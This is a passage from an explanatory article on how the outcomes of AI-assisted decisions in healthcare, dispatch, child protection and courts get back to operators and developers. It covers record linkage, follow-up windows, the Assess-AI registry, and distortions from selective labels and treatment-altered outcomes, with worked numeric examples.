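# How the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions get back to the people who use and build the systems

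## What outcome feedback is and why it often fails to arrive

Hospitals, ambulance services, child protection agencies, benefits offices and courts use software that advises staff on decisions about people. The software may estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, rank emergency calls by urgency, or score the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date. Such software is decision support, meaning that it gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to the person who makes the decision. The operator is the frontline worker who receives the advice and decides, such as a nurse, a dispatcher or a caseworker. The service organisation is the hospital, agency or court that deploys the system, and the developer is the outside vendor or in-house team that builds and updates it.

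Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, given to someone who helped make the decision or build the system used to make it. Without this feedback, operators can't tell whether they were wise to trust the system's advice, and developers can't tell whether the advice was right. Most of the evidence comes from health care, where clinicians worked with very little outcome feedback long before they had AI advice. Developers of AI systems need the same information but have less direct access to it.

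### One alert, followed to the end

The following case is invented, but each step is ordinary. A woman of 68 is recovering from a hip operation. At ten past two in the morning, the hospital's record system shows an alert that her estimated risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has passed the hospital's threshold. The nurse takes her temperature and blood pressure, finds both worrying, and calls the doctor on duty. The doctor agrees with the alert, sends blood to the laboratory to be tested for bacteria, and starts antibiotics and fluids. The patient moves to intensive care at six, and the nurse and the doctor go home at seven.

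Two days later the laboratory reports no bacteria, and a scan shows an inflamed pancreas. The intensive care team stops the antibiotics and treats the pancreas, and the patient leaves hospital on the eleventh day. Someone on her last ward writes "acute pancreatitis" in the discharge summary, and a clerk turns that into a billing code.

The nurse and the doctor remember the case as sepsis that they caught early. The developer receives a monthly report of how many alerts fired and how quickly staff opened them, and they opened this one quickly. The discharge summary gives the diagnosis as pancreatitis, which suggests the alert was wrong, but none of them has any reason to read the summary. The same thing will happen when the next patient with pancreatitis sets off the alert.

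The information should have passed through eight stages:

1. Advice: the system shows an alert, with a score and a time.
2. Decision: the operator accepts the advice or overrides it. (An override is a decision to act against the system's advice.)
3. Action: staff give the treatment, or hold it back.
4. Outcome: the patient recovers, worsens, or turns out to have something else.
5. Record: someone writes the outcome down, often in another department and for another purpose, such as billing.
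6. Analysis: someone joins that record to the original advice and works out what it implies about the advice.
7. Return: the result reaches an operator, the service organisation or the developer.
8. Change: the recipient does something differently.

In the invented case, the first five stages took place and the last three did not. Real hospitals often stop at the same point. According to *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, electronic record systems hold large volumes of data on patient outcomes but have no ready function for learning from them.

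A recorded outcome becomes a label once a developer checks a prediction against it or trains a model on it. The label delay is the time between the prediction and when its outcome can be known. It is two days in the pancreas case, and perhaps years for a decision about a child's safety. When nobody can observe an outcome directly, a proxy outcome stands in for it, as a second referral to a child protection agency stands in for abuse. Even a label that arrives promptly can mislead, because some outcomes come to light only for people who received a particular decision (selective labels), and others change because staff acted on the prediction (treatment-altered outcomes).

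### Who can change what

An operator can change how much she relies on the system. For example, a doctor who learned that an alert often fires for pancreatitis would still respond to it, but he might order a scan sooner. Only the developer can change the score behind the alert. Because one case isn't enough to justify retraining a model, the developer needs many cases, each linking the system's advice to the outcome.

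The service organisation sits between the two. It decides who receives the alert, what threshold triggers it, what staff are expected to do next, and whether to keep the system. It can also ask whether it was using the alert to pursue the right goal, which writers on organisations call double-loop learning.

Outcome feedback can therefore arrive and still achieve nothing, because it went to someone who could not fix the fault. If alerts go unanswered between half past six and half past seven every morning, for example, a developer cannot rearrange the shift handover. If the model misreads the results of one laboratory, a ward manager can warn her staff and complain to the vendor, but she cannot fix the model. The three recipients also need the information in different forms. Operators can learn from single cases they remember, while a hospital needs rates across wards and months, and a developer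 needs a dataset.

### Agreement, procedure and satisfaction

Service organisations that monitor a decision-support system have cheaper things to count than outcomes, and it is easy to mistake them for outcome feedback.

Agreement is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can log how often operators accept the advice. But accepting wrong advice counts as a success on this measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review (a survey that maps existing research on a subject), describes a study in which a language model helped doctors read brain scans. The doctors' diagnoses improved on average, but the model also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. The review also reports a probable case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, from a system in clinical use. A log of agreement would have recorded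 such cases as successes.

Feedback on procedure, such as whether staff took blood before giving antibiotics and gave the antibiotics within the hour, is different from feedback on outcomes. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* surveyed 40 feedback schemes in the United Kingdom and found that 31 gave ambulance staff patient outcomes, four gave them information on their clinical performance, and five gave both. The survey covered only existing schemes, so it cannot show how many crews have none. Hospital training seems to focus more on procedure than on outcomes. According to *What Happened to My Patient?*, studies have looked at feedback to junior doctors on their procedures, their quality metrics and their supervisors' corrections, but few teaching programmes have addressed how the patient fared in the end.

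Some software buyers also treat users' satisfaction with a system as evidence that it improves outcomes. *Reporting Outcomes of Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Patients to Referring Physicians* (Cifra, Tigges and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sends emergency doctors a report on the children they referred to intensive care. Six intensive care physicians who tried it gave it an average of 88.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which counts as excellent. The team drew no conclusion about patients from that score, and left the effect on practice and on patients to later research.

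All three measures can improve while patients do worse. In a hypothetical hospital with 200 sepsis patients a year, 10% of those the alert catches die, compared with 30% of those it misses. Staff complain about false alarms, so the developer raises the alert threshold.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in a year | 400 | 150 |
| Alerts that doctors accept | 45% | 85% |
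| Accepted alerts with treatment on time | 80% | 95% |
| Staff rating of the system, out of 10 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Sepsis patients the alert catches | 160 | 120 |
| Sepsis patients who die | 28 | 36 |

Doctors accept a larger share of the alerts because the remaining ones are for obvious cases. Nurses treat patients faster because they have fewer alarms to answer, and everybody likes the system better. The eight additional deaths are among the 40 patients for whom the alert no longer fires. When an alert doesn't fire, doctors have nothing to agree with, no procedure starts, and staff don't complain because they don't know an alert is missing.

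The example assumes fixed death rates. In a real hospital the update might have saved lives, because staff who get fewer false alarms can give more attention to the true ones. The agreement, procedure and satisfaction figures would look the same either way. Only the last row of the table would show the difference, and filling it in requires finding the sepsis patients the system missed.

### How often the loop stays open

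Most of what researchers know about missing outcome feedback comes from clinicians working without AI. Cifra, Sittig and Singh (2021), in *Bridging the feedback gap*, argue that clinicians need to learn outcomes to stay calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. A prediction system is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients it scores at 20% have the event.

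According to their article, emergency physicians in Canada reported getting any outcome feedback on 15% of their cases. The figure comes from a 2006 survey of 231 physicians at hospitals within 100 km of Ottawa. It seems to be the sum of two medians, 10% for cases where the news arrived by itself and 5% for cases where the physician went looking for it. The physicians estimated these shares from memory, and any error is probably upwards because doctors feel they ought to follow up on their patients.

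The same article reports that 58% of US internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) almost never or only sometimes learned what became of their patients. The 58 looks like a count mistaken for a percentage. In the probable source, *Closing the loop* (Shenvi, Feupe and colleagues, 2018), 58 of 78 residents gave this answer, which is 74%. Eighteen of the 78 were training in emergency medicine rather than internal medicine, and the question was about hospital patients whom the residents had handed over to another team. All of them worked at one teaching hospital in San Diego, and only about half of those invited replied, so neither percentage is a national rate.

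Shenvi and colleagues used the hospital's access logs, as well as residents' recollections, to check whether residents reopened a patient's electronic chart within 14 days of handing the patient over. Residents did so after 67% of 2,769 handovers on the medical wards, but after only 2% of 3,906 handovers in the emergency department. On the night shifts that admit new patients, the rate was 3%. The ward figure probably overstates how often residents followed up on outcomes, because they may reopen charts merely to finish discharge paperwork. The logs also miss anything residents learned in conversation. Even so, the gap is very large, and it is in the worst place, because emergency and night staff make the first diagnosis, when the least is certain.

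Of the 78 residents in the survey, 74 called learning patients' outcomes important to their education, and only two agreed that its low value was a barrier. The barriers they reported were the lack of any reliable way to keep track of former patients (56 residents) and too little time (50). Only two said that somebody else often sent them the information.

Ambulance crews also often lack outcome feedback. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* finds structured feedback largely absent for emergency crews in Germany, especially for those who are not physicians, and identifies both legal and technical obstacles. The paramedics in *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach* described formal feedback as missing or inadequate, or as something that came with complaints, commendations and major incidents. A paramedic who gets feedback only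 in such cases learns little about how often her ordinary judgements are right.

In *Improving Resident Feedback on Diagnostic Reasoning after Handovers* (2019), day-shift doctors filled in a form for the night-shift colleagues who had admitted the patient. Across 544 forms, the diagnosis changed in 43.7% of cases, and in 12.7% the change was major. Without such forms, night doctors work in what Shenvi and colleagues call an "open-loop" system, where a doctor who doesn't learn the outcome keeps the same habits of judgement as she would if it had been good.

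Much of the feedback that does arrive changes nothing. A 2022 article by Cifra and colleagues reports a survey across Iowa in which clinicians who sent children to intensive care heard the outcome for 40% of them. Of the clinicians who heard anything, 13% learned something unexpected, and 40% of that group, or about one in twenty of those who heard, changed their practice as a result. Nobody can tell beforehand which cases will be surprising, so feedback services have to report the expected outcomes as well to catch the surprising ones.

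The Iowa team then built the missing return stage at one hospital, where some reports were still lost even though everyone wanted them to arrive. Over six months the team generated 119 reports. Intensive care physicians checked and sent 98 of them, and emergency clinicians read 86. An older setting in the record software deleted the 21 unsent reports before any physician could review them. The setting removed waiting drafts whenever a user sent an unrelated letter from the same application, and the team corrected it. The record system filled in 86% of the text automatically, and the emergency clinician read the report on average 6.8 days after seeing the child. The return stage is therefore feasible and takes a modest amount of physicians' time, at least inside one hospital where both departments share a record system.

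The evidence is much thinner for AI systems in live use. El Arab and colleagues searched four research databases up to the end of February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development, and kept 18 of the 628 records they screened. Only some of these studies followed a system in live use, while others ran a system silently alongside care, tested methods of monitoring, probed for weaknesses before deployment, or studied how hospitals organise their oversight. The direct evidence is limited, comes mostly from high-income countries, and leans towards radiology. The reviewers left out regulators' databases and vendors' documents, so developers may well know more than they have published.

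The lean towards radiology especially matters for outcome feedback because a radiologist usually reports on the same image that the AI has read, so a monitoring team can compare the two readings within hours or days. This comparison measures whether the AI agrees with the radiologist more than it measures what happened to the patient. An overnight sepsis alert has no second reading to compare it with.

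## Linking the advice, the decision and the outcome in one record

The developer of the sepsis alert could have learned about the inflamed pancreas if someone had matched the discharge summary to the alert that fired eleven days earlier. The hospital had both records, probably in different systems. Matching them is useful only if the hospital stored enough information to judge the alert and people agree on what would have made it correct.

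### What to store for each case

*Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data* (Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) recommends monitoring a tool's inputs and outputs, how staff use it, and what happens to patients. The table applies this advice to the record of a single case, using invented details for the sepsis patient.

| What to store | In the sepsis case | What nobody can work out without it |
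|---|---|---|
| Model version and alert threshold | Version 3.2, threshold 6% | Whether a change in results came from an update or from different patients |
| Inputs as they stood at the time | Temperature 38.6°C, a blood count from the previous afternoon, one test result still missing | Whether the fault lay in the model or in old and missing data |
| Output | Risk of 9%, at 02:10 | Whether the risks are calibrated, and what another threshold would have done |
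| Whether and when the operator saw it | Nurse opened the alert at 02:14 | Whether the advice was bad or nobody read it in time |
| What the operator did | Blood tests at 02:40, antibiotics at 03:05 | Whether treatment could have affected the outcome |
| Why | "Fever, low blood pressure, agree with alert" | Whether the alert changed the doctor's mind |
| Outcome, with its date and source | Acute pancreatitis, on a scan two days later | Whether the advice was right |

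Storing the model version takes little effort, but it is easy to forget. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body of US radiologists, raised this issue in comments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Reviewers can interpret a shift in a model's performance only if the monitoring database shows when the version changed.

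Inputs need more care because hospital records change after the model has used them. A nurse who measures a blood pressure at two may type it in at four, and a laboratory may correct a result the next day. An analyst who reconstructs the inputs a month later will then test the model on information it didn't have when it gave its advice. Zusterzeel and colleagues point out that data flow through a live record system differently from how the system stores them, which is one reason to run a new tool silently before staff see its output.

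Stored inputs also help explain why a model has stopped working. In an example from the same white paper, a model learns that patients who get a test for Lyme disease are more likely to have it, because doctors order the test only when they suspect the disease. If a hospital starts testing everybody, being tested no longer helps predict who has the disease. An analyst who sees the predictions get worse can find the jump in testing only if the inputs were stored.

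The software should save every score, including those too low to trigger an alert. A hospital that saves only the alerts from a sepsis model can still find the patients the model missed by searching diagnoses, but it can't tell whether they scored just under the threshold or far below it. Lowering the threshold would help if they scored just under it, but would only add false alarms if they scored far below.

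The time when staff saw the advice matters because accurate advice can come too late. If the doctor had ordered antibiotics at ten to two, an alert at ten past two would have been no use to him, but an analysis that ignored the times would count the alert as a success. The doctor's reason for acting is harder to collect because he has to type it in the middle of the night, but even a few words help a developer tell a considered override from an alert that somebody closed by accident.

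### Choosing the outcome

Before filling in the last row of the table, somebody has to decide what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it. The answers differ a great deal between services.

For sepsis the wait is short, at most a few days, but the outcome is hard to define. A hospital can count the patients with a billing code for sepsis, those whose measurements meet a set of clinical criteria, or those whom doctors judge to have had it after reading the chart. Each method picks out a somewhat different group. A blood test for bacteria doesn't settle the question, because many patients with sepsis test negative. The time window matters too. If an alert fires on Monday and the patient develops sepsis from an infected drip on Saturday, the alert counts as false with a 24-hour window but correct with a seven-day window, even though the infection hadn't begun when it fired.

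Cancer screening has a firmer outcome, but the wait for it can be much longer. When software flags a breast X-ray and a biopsy follows, the service knows within weeks whether the patient has cancer. If the software passes the image as normal, a missed cancer comes to light only when it causes symptoms or when the next round of screening finds it. The United Kingdom invites most women every three years, so the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. A cancer that appears between rounds doesn't prove the software made an error, because the tumour may have been absent or too small to see on the day of the X-ray. Radiologists have to re-examine the old image and judge whether it showed signs of cancer.

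Child protection agencies often use a second referral within a set period as a proxy for abuse, but it is a doubtful one because it depends on an adult noticing something and deciding to call. A child who sees a teacher, a nurse and a social worker every week has three people who might call, while a baby who rarely leaves the flat may have none. A spiteful neighbour's call also counts the same as a doctor's. A model that predicted re-referral perfectly would therefore predict who gets reported, and the agency would still have to find out how closely that matches who gets hurt. Removal of the child from home is a more serious event, but the agency and the courts decide on it, so it partly reflects their own habits.

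Court records of outcomes can mislead, although courts seem to have the easiest task because a clerk notes whether a released defendant came to the hearing. (Defendants who stay in jail have no such outcome to record, a case of selective labels.) "Failure to appear" covers both a man who left the country and a man who went to the wrong courtroom and came back the next morning. The period in which failures are counted also varies, because it ends when the case does. Suppose two defendants each have a 5% chance of missing any given hearing, independently of other hearings. One has two hearings and the other has ten. The first has about a 10% chance of at least one failure to appear, and the second about 40%. If a court compares only whether each defendant ever missed a hearing, it will conclude that the second is four times as unreliable because his case took longer.

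When records aren't enough to determine the outcome, a service can ask experts to review cases. This is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree with each other. They also know how the case ended, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. Hiding the system's score from the reviewers at least keeps it from influencing them. The sample should include cases in which the system raised no alert, so that reviewers can find what it missed.

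### Waiting for the window to close

Once a service has chosen a follow-up window, the most recent cases are always incomplete. If the window is 30 days, a patient who has gone ten days without an event isn't yet a negative case.

Suppose a service scores 20 cases a day for 30 days, and the outcome is any emergency readmission within 30 days of the score. If an analyst wants results on day 45, only the 300 cases scored on days 1 to 15 have a final outcome, because their 30-day windows have closed. The windows for the other 300 are still open, and the last of them will close on day 60.

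To see how much this matters, assume that 10% of the patients return within their window and that the returns fall evenly across the 30 days. By day 45, 30 patients from the first half have returned, and so have 22 from the second half, with 8 more still to come. The analyst could count them in three ways:

| Method on day 45 | Cases | Readmissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, with open ones counted as negative unless the patient has returned | 600 | 52 | 8.7% |
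| Closed cases, plus open cases in which the patient has returned | 322 | 52 | 16.1% |
| Closed cases only | 300 | 30 | 10.0% |

Only the last method gives the true rate. The first makes a well-calibrated model appear to overestimate risk. It also creates a false downward trend when the rate is charted by date, because patients scored on day 30 have had only 15 days to return and their rate is still 5%. The second method uses only outcomes that are certain, which overstates the rate because a readmission counts as soon as it happens, while a patient who isn't readmitted counts only once the follow-up period ends.

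The label delay is longer than the window if the record takes time to arrive. If readmissions reach the analyst's database 14 days late, only the 20 cases from day 1 are complete on day 45. A service that can't wait can use a shorter window for every case, such as seven days, though this measures something slightly different. It can also use survival analysis, a family of statistical methods that take into account how many days each case has been observed so far. Both options need the dates of the advice and the event, not just a yes or no in the outcome column.

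### When the outcome doesn't show which decision was right

Waiting for the final outcome doesn't help if that outcome is weak evidence about the decision. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at a control room in Wales that sends specialist teams, by helicopter or car, to patients who need intensive care before they reach hospital. The control room had no AI advice. The researchers wanted to know where such advice might help and how to judge its quality. One researcher spent more than 50 hours among the staff and about as long in meetings and discussions, and then recorded staff interactions over 22 hours of shifts.

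Two people, a clinician and an allocator, watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to an average of 15. They make three decisions before each dispatch. First they choose which calls to open, based on a single line of text. Then they decide whether to find out more by listening in on the call or contacting someone at the scene. Finally they decide whether to send a team.

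The service's records show whether a team gave the patient specialist treatment once it arrived, but Wilson and colleagues give several reasons not to use this to label a dispatch right or wrong. A patient who was an excellent candidate may die before the team can begin, and the record will show no treatment. Another patient may need a specialist beside her on the way to hospital in case she gets worse. If she doesn't, the record looks the same as one from a wasted journey. The service's routine data also don't show which of the patients who got no team would have benefited from one. Hospital notes contain some of this information, but the researchers judged that a reliable set of such cases would be difficult and costly to put together.

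The earlier decisions are even harder to label. A model can't learn much about how to sort 2,000 calls from fifteen dispatches. By the time a patient recovers or dies, staff have made three decisions in the control room and several more at the scene, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the outcome. The right decision also depends on the other calls. Staff can open almost every call on a quiet day, but on a busy day each one they open leaves less time for the others. Opening a borderline call can therefore be a mistake on a busy day even if it would have been sensible on a quiet one, whatever happens to the patient.

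The dispatchers know some things that are never recorded in a database, such as when each team is likely to be free and which ambulance crews have skills or equipment that differ from the official list. An analyst with a complete log of the software would still have to guess why a dispatcher held a team back.

For these reasons Wilson and colleagues turned to the judgement of the clinicians, who spend most of their shifts on the field teams and know what a suitable patient looks like. They regard this judgement as the closest the service is ever likely to get to a correct answer. The researchers propose putting a simple score beside each call on the list, to help with the first decision only. On each shift, clinicians would give feedback on a small sample of calls where they disagreed with the score. This is quick for the first decision, when the call is one line of text. For the second it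 would probably take too long to be practical, and for the third the researchers expect the cost to be prohibitive.

The proposal is sensible, but the study didn't test it. Its obvious weakness is that labels from clinicians measure agreement with clinicians. If clinicians comment only when they disagree with the score, no one will review the calls that both wrongly passed over. Checking hospital notes for a small random sample of the calls that both passed over would be useful, even at some expense.

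Expert judgement was enough to show that one tool at the same control room worked badly. Ambulance call-takers could once flag calls that might need a specialist team. Staff found that the flags included many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, so the service eventually removed the feature.

### Why the records stay apart

The outcome is often recorded by a different organisation from the one that made the decision. An ambulance service hands its patients over to hospitals, a screening programme depends on whoever later diagnoses the cancer, and a family known to one child protection agency can move to the next county. An outcome that nobody could find can then look the same as one that never happened. Suppose a hospital uses a model to score 1,000 patients for their risk of death, and 100 of them die within 30 days, 20 after transfer to another hospital. The first hospital's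 records show only 80 deaths. If the hospital transfers its sickest patients, the missing deaths will be concentrated among the highest scores, and the model will seem to have raised false alarms about patients who did die. The outcome column therefore needs separate values for "not found" and "no event".

Privacy law limits who may look at patients' records. In the United States, the main rules are the health privacy law HIPAA and the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research, along with state and local laws. Zusterzeel and colleagues explain that these can apply differently depending on who uses the data, so a hospital may be able to check its own patients' records more easily than a vendor could. They suggest that some of the rules may need updating before anyone can evaluate these tools in real time. They also recommend that organisations exchanging data use secure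 platforms and written agreements on how the data may be used.

Another approach is for each site to analyse its own data and share only the results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested this federated design for radiology in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, and concluded from a computer-based feasibility study that it could work as an early warning system. Their system tracks the quality of the inputs, the spread of the AI's outputs and the AI's agreement with human readers, so it does not need data on outcomes.

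Linking the records is also harder when another organisation controls the software. If a vendor keeps the scores on its own servers and the hospital keeps the diagnoses, neither can check the predictions alone. Public bodies have this problem too. The Welsh dispatchers use a call list that the wider ambulance service commissions and maintains. They can make small additions through the supplier's web interface, but any other change has to wait until the ambulance service has the time and the budget.

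Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, say that monitoring radiology AI takes the most staff time at the start, and again when a hospital upgrades a scanner or a vendor changes a model. All three hold posts at the ACR, which runs the programme they describe, and they give no figures for the hours involved.

### A working registry for radiology AI

That programme, Assess-AI, is the clearest example of linkage in operation. ACR launched it in November 2024 as a national registry for AI systems that read medical images (ACR, 2024). According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits details of the imaging study, the AI's result, the patient's demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. Software at the hospital helps remove identifying details before the data leaves, and the only protected health information the registry requires is the study date.

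The registry then needs the radiologist's findings, which are written in free text. A large language model extracts the answer to a narrow question from each report, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result and calculates how often the two agree, both for the site and for comparable sites. ACR calls the extracted answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them, and it acknowledges that language models make mistakes.

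When the report and the AI's output disagree, hospital staff can open both alongside the images and decide which was wrong. They can do this because the hospital keeps the key that connects the anonymous record to the patient. Coombs and colleagues say the registry also tracks model versions, scanners and imaging protocols, so a hospital can see whether agreement fell after one of them changed.

ACR (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including collapsed lungs, fractures of the neck and breast density. The number of sites is less clear. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated article from after the launch, reports four health systems fully live, with dozens more signing contracts or setting up. The 22 health systems with 965 facilities that it also mentions are in a separate ACR scheme, which certifies hospitals'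 preparations for AI. Price may not be the main barrier, at least for larger hospitals, because the listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on size, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries.

ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a report that lists failed links, meaning AI results that arrived without the matching image data or radiologist's report. These cases appear only in the view for a whole organisation, not in the view for a single facility. Such a list is worth having in any linked dataset because it lets people count the failures and check whether they come mostly from one scanner or ward.

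Assess-AI falls short of the minimum record because it links the advice to the decision but not to the outcome. It therefore measures only whether the radiologist and the AI agreed. None of its four kinds of data shows whether the radiologist had already seen the AI's result when writing the report. The registry also holds nothing that identifies patients, so it can't detect that someone with a "normal" scan came back two days later with a bleed. The hospital has both the key and the later records, so it could find this out, but it would have to link them itself.

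A broader American effort is at an early stage. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, has announced an FDA contract to track AI-enabled devices in hospitals and publish how they perform. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals and will recruit them until March 2027.

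## Why recorded outcomes can mislead

A hospital could link every alert to a diagnosis and still misjudge the alerts, because staff decisions affect which outcomes are recorded (selective labels) and the outcomes themselves (treatment-altered outcomes). Selective labels leave gaps in the outcome column, which an analyst can at least count. A treatment-altered outcome leaves no gap, and the entry is accurate, but it isn't the outcome the model was built to predict.

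To keep the two problems apart, let X be the information the system uses about a person, and let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens. S = 1 means the decision lets someone observe Y, and A = 1 means the person gets extra treatment because of the advice. Y(1) is the outcome with the extra treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Bail is the standard example of selective labels. Only defendants whom the judge releases (S = 1) can miss a hearing, so court records let a developer estimate P(Y | X, S = 1), the risk among released defendants with a given file. But the judge needs P(Y | X), the risk among all defendants with that file. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical statisticians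 had been studying a closely related problem in diagnostic tests since at least 1983.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge speaks to each of them and detains the 40 who seem least likely to come back, perhaps because no relative came to court with them. Of the 60 she releases, 6 miss a hearing. Suppose 16 of the 40 in jail would have missed one too. The risk is then 10% among the released defendants and 22% among all 100. A model trained on the court's records would predict a 10% risk for every defendant, because the records show outcomes only for those who were released. If a judge trusted the model and released all 100, 22 would miss a hearing instead of the predicted 10.

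In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of other reforms. A model trained on records from before such a change has no outcomes for many of the people judges now release.

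In the bail example, the model gets the level of risk wrong. Selection can also reverse the order, so that the people at lowest risk get the highest scores. Schubert and colleagues found this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The syndrome includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which a blood test finds no sign that any of the muscle has died. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, which means passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Because the procedure is invasive, they reserve it for patients they already suspect have the syndrome.

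The study used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Patients were catheterised within ten days of 2,437 visits, while 65,854 visits led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

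Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no label from that test, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of visits. On this measure, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance for all three models. An AUROC of 0.381 means that a patient who went on to have a cardiac event got a lower score than one who didn't about 62% of the time. Results for deaths alone were similar, at 0.387 to 0.442.

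### How selection reverses a ranking

Heart attacks often change the ECG, but unstable angina can leave it looking normal. When a doctor sends a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation, it is usually for some other reason, such as symptoms or a blood test. The model has only the normal ECG and the diagnosis that followed.

In the table's invented example, doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 80 of the 100 with hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and only 20 of the 900 who are healthy.

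| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease the ECG can't show | 100 | 100 |
| With disease the ECG can show | 0 | 200 |
| Share with disease | 10% | 30% |
| Tested patients | 100 | 800 |
| Tested patients with disease | 80 | 240 |
| Share with disease among the tested | 80% | 30% |
| Untested patients | 900 | 200 |
| Untested patients with disease | 20 | 60 |
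| Share with disease among the untested | 2% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients predicts an 80% risk for those with a normal ECG and a 30% risk for those with an abnormal one. These predictions are correct for tested patients. But among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG have the higher risk, and untested patients are the ones a hospital would most want to be warned about.

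Schubert and colleagues derive the effect from Bayes' rule. Among patients with the same ECG, let *a* be the chance that doctors test someone with hidden disease and *b* the chance that they test someone without it. The ordinary odds of hidden disease are multiplied by *a*/*b* in the tested group and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) in the untested group. For the normal ECGs in the table, *a* is 80% and *b* is 2.2%, so selection multiplies the odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1. For the abnormal ECGs, *a* and *b* are equal, so the odds stay the same. The ranking reverses when the resulting gap in hidden disease (80% against 10% in the table) exceeds the gap in visible disease (20% against 0%).

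In the researchers' simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some disease didn't show on the ECG. When testing was fully targeted at patients with clinical signs, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once such disease made up about 35 to 40% of cases.

The team then looked for the same pattern in real data from a hospital in Chongqing, where doctors had examined every patient's heart arteries and recorded the type of disease. Unstable angina accounted for 70% of the cases. The team trained a separate model for each type and applied it to the untested emergency patients from the first hospital. The models trained on heart attacks predicted later cardiac events with an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. The model trained on unstable angina reached 0.310, and the model trained on all types reached 0.517. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from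 the unstable angina model, 34.3% later had cardiac events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

The mechanism is convincing, but it is uncertain how much of the observed reversal it explains. A later cardiac event is only a proxy for missed disease, since some missed cases never lead to one and some events have other causes. The main comparison also changes both the patients and the outcome. The unstable angina model scored only 0.402 for cardiac events among catheterised patients, so some of its failure seems to come from the change of outcome. Some untested patients may also have been too frail for catheterisation, with an abnormal ECG and a poor outlook for other reasons.

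A developer can reduce the danger by training the model on the types of disease the input can show, or by adding to the input the symptoms and blood test results that doctors use to choose whom to test. Either way, the developer still needs to check the model on people outside the testing pathway.

### Outcomes that the advice has changed

Now suppose a hospital records the outcome of every patient, so selection isn't a problem. A model scores 1,000 patients and flags 200, who each have a 40% risk of a dangerous deterioration if they get no extra treatment. The other 800 each have a 5% risk. Without the alert, 80 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors give every flagged patient extra treatment, which halves their risk.

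The hospital will record 40 events among the 200 flagged patients, or 20%, although the model predicted 40%. The model's sensitivity, the share of all events that occur in flagged patients, will appear to fall from 80 out of 120 (67%) to 40 out of 80 (50%). The alert has prevented 40 events, but the model now seems to exaggerate risk and miss half the cases. The model predicted every patient's outcome without the alert, Y(0), but the hospital recorded flagged patients' outcomes with it, Y(1). On a monitoring chart, the drop would look like a failing model, and doctors who saw four in five flagged patients stay well might start to doubt the alert.

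Acting on a prediction can also distort the records in the opposite direction, by making the prediction come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a prediction of readmission, which leads staff to prevent it, with a prediction of death, which can lead them to withdraw life-saving treatment and so cause the death. Suppose the 40% is the risk of death with full treatment, and it rises to 70% when doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing care.

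| | Nobody acts on the score | Flagged patients get effective extra treatment | Flagged patients lose treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| Events among 800 others | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients with the event | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 78% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| All events | 120 | 80 | 180 |

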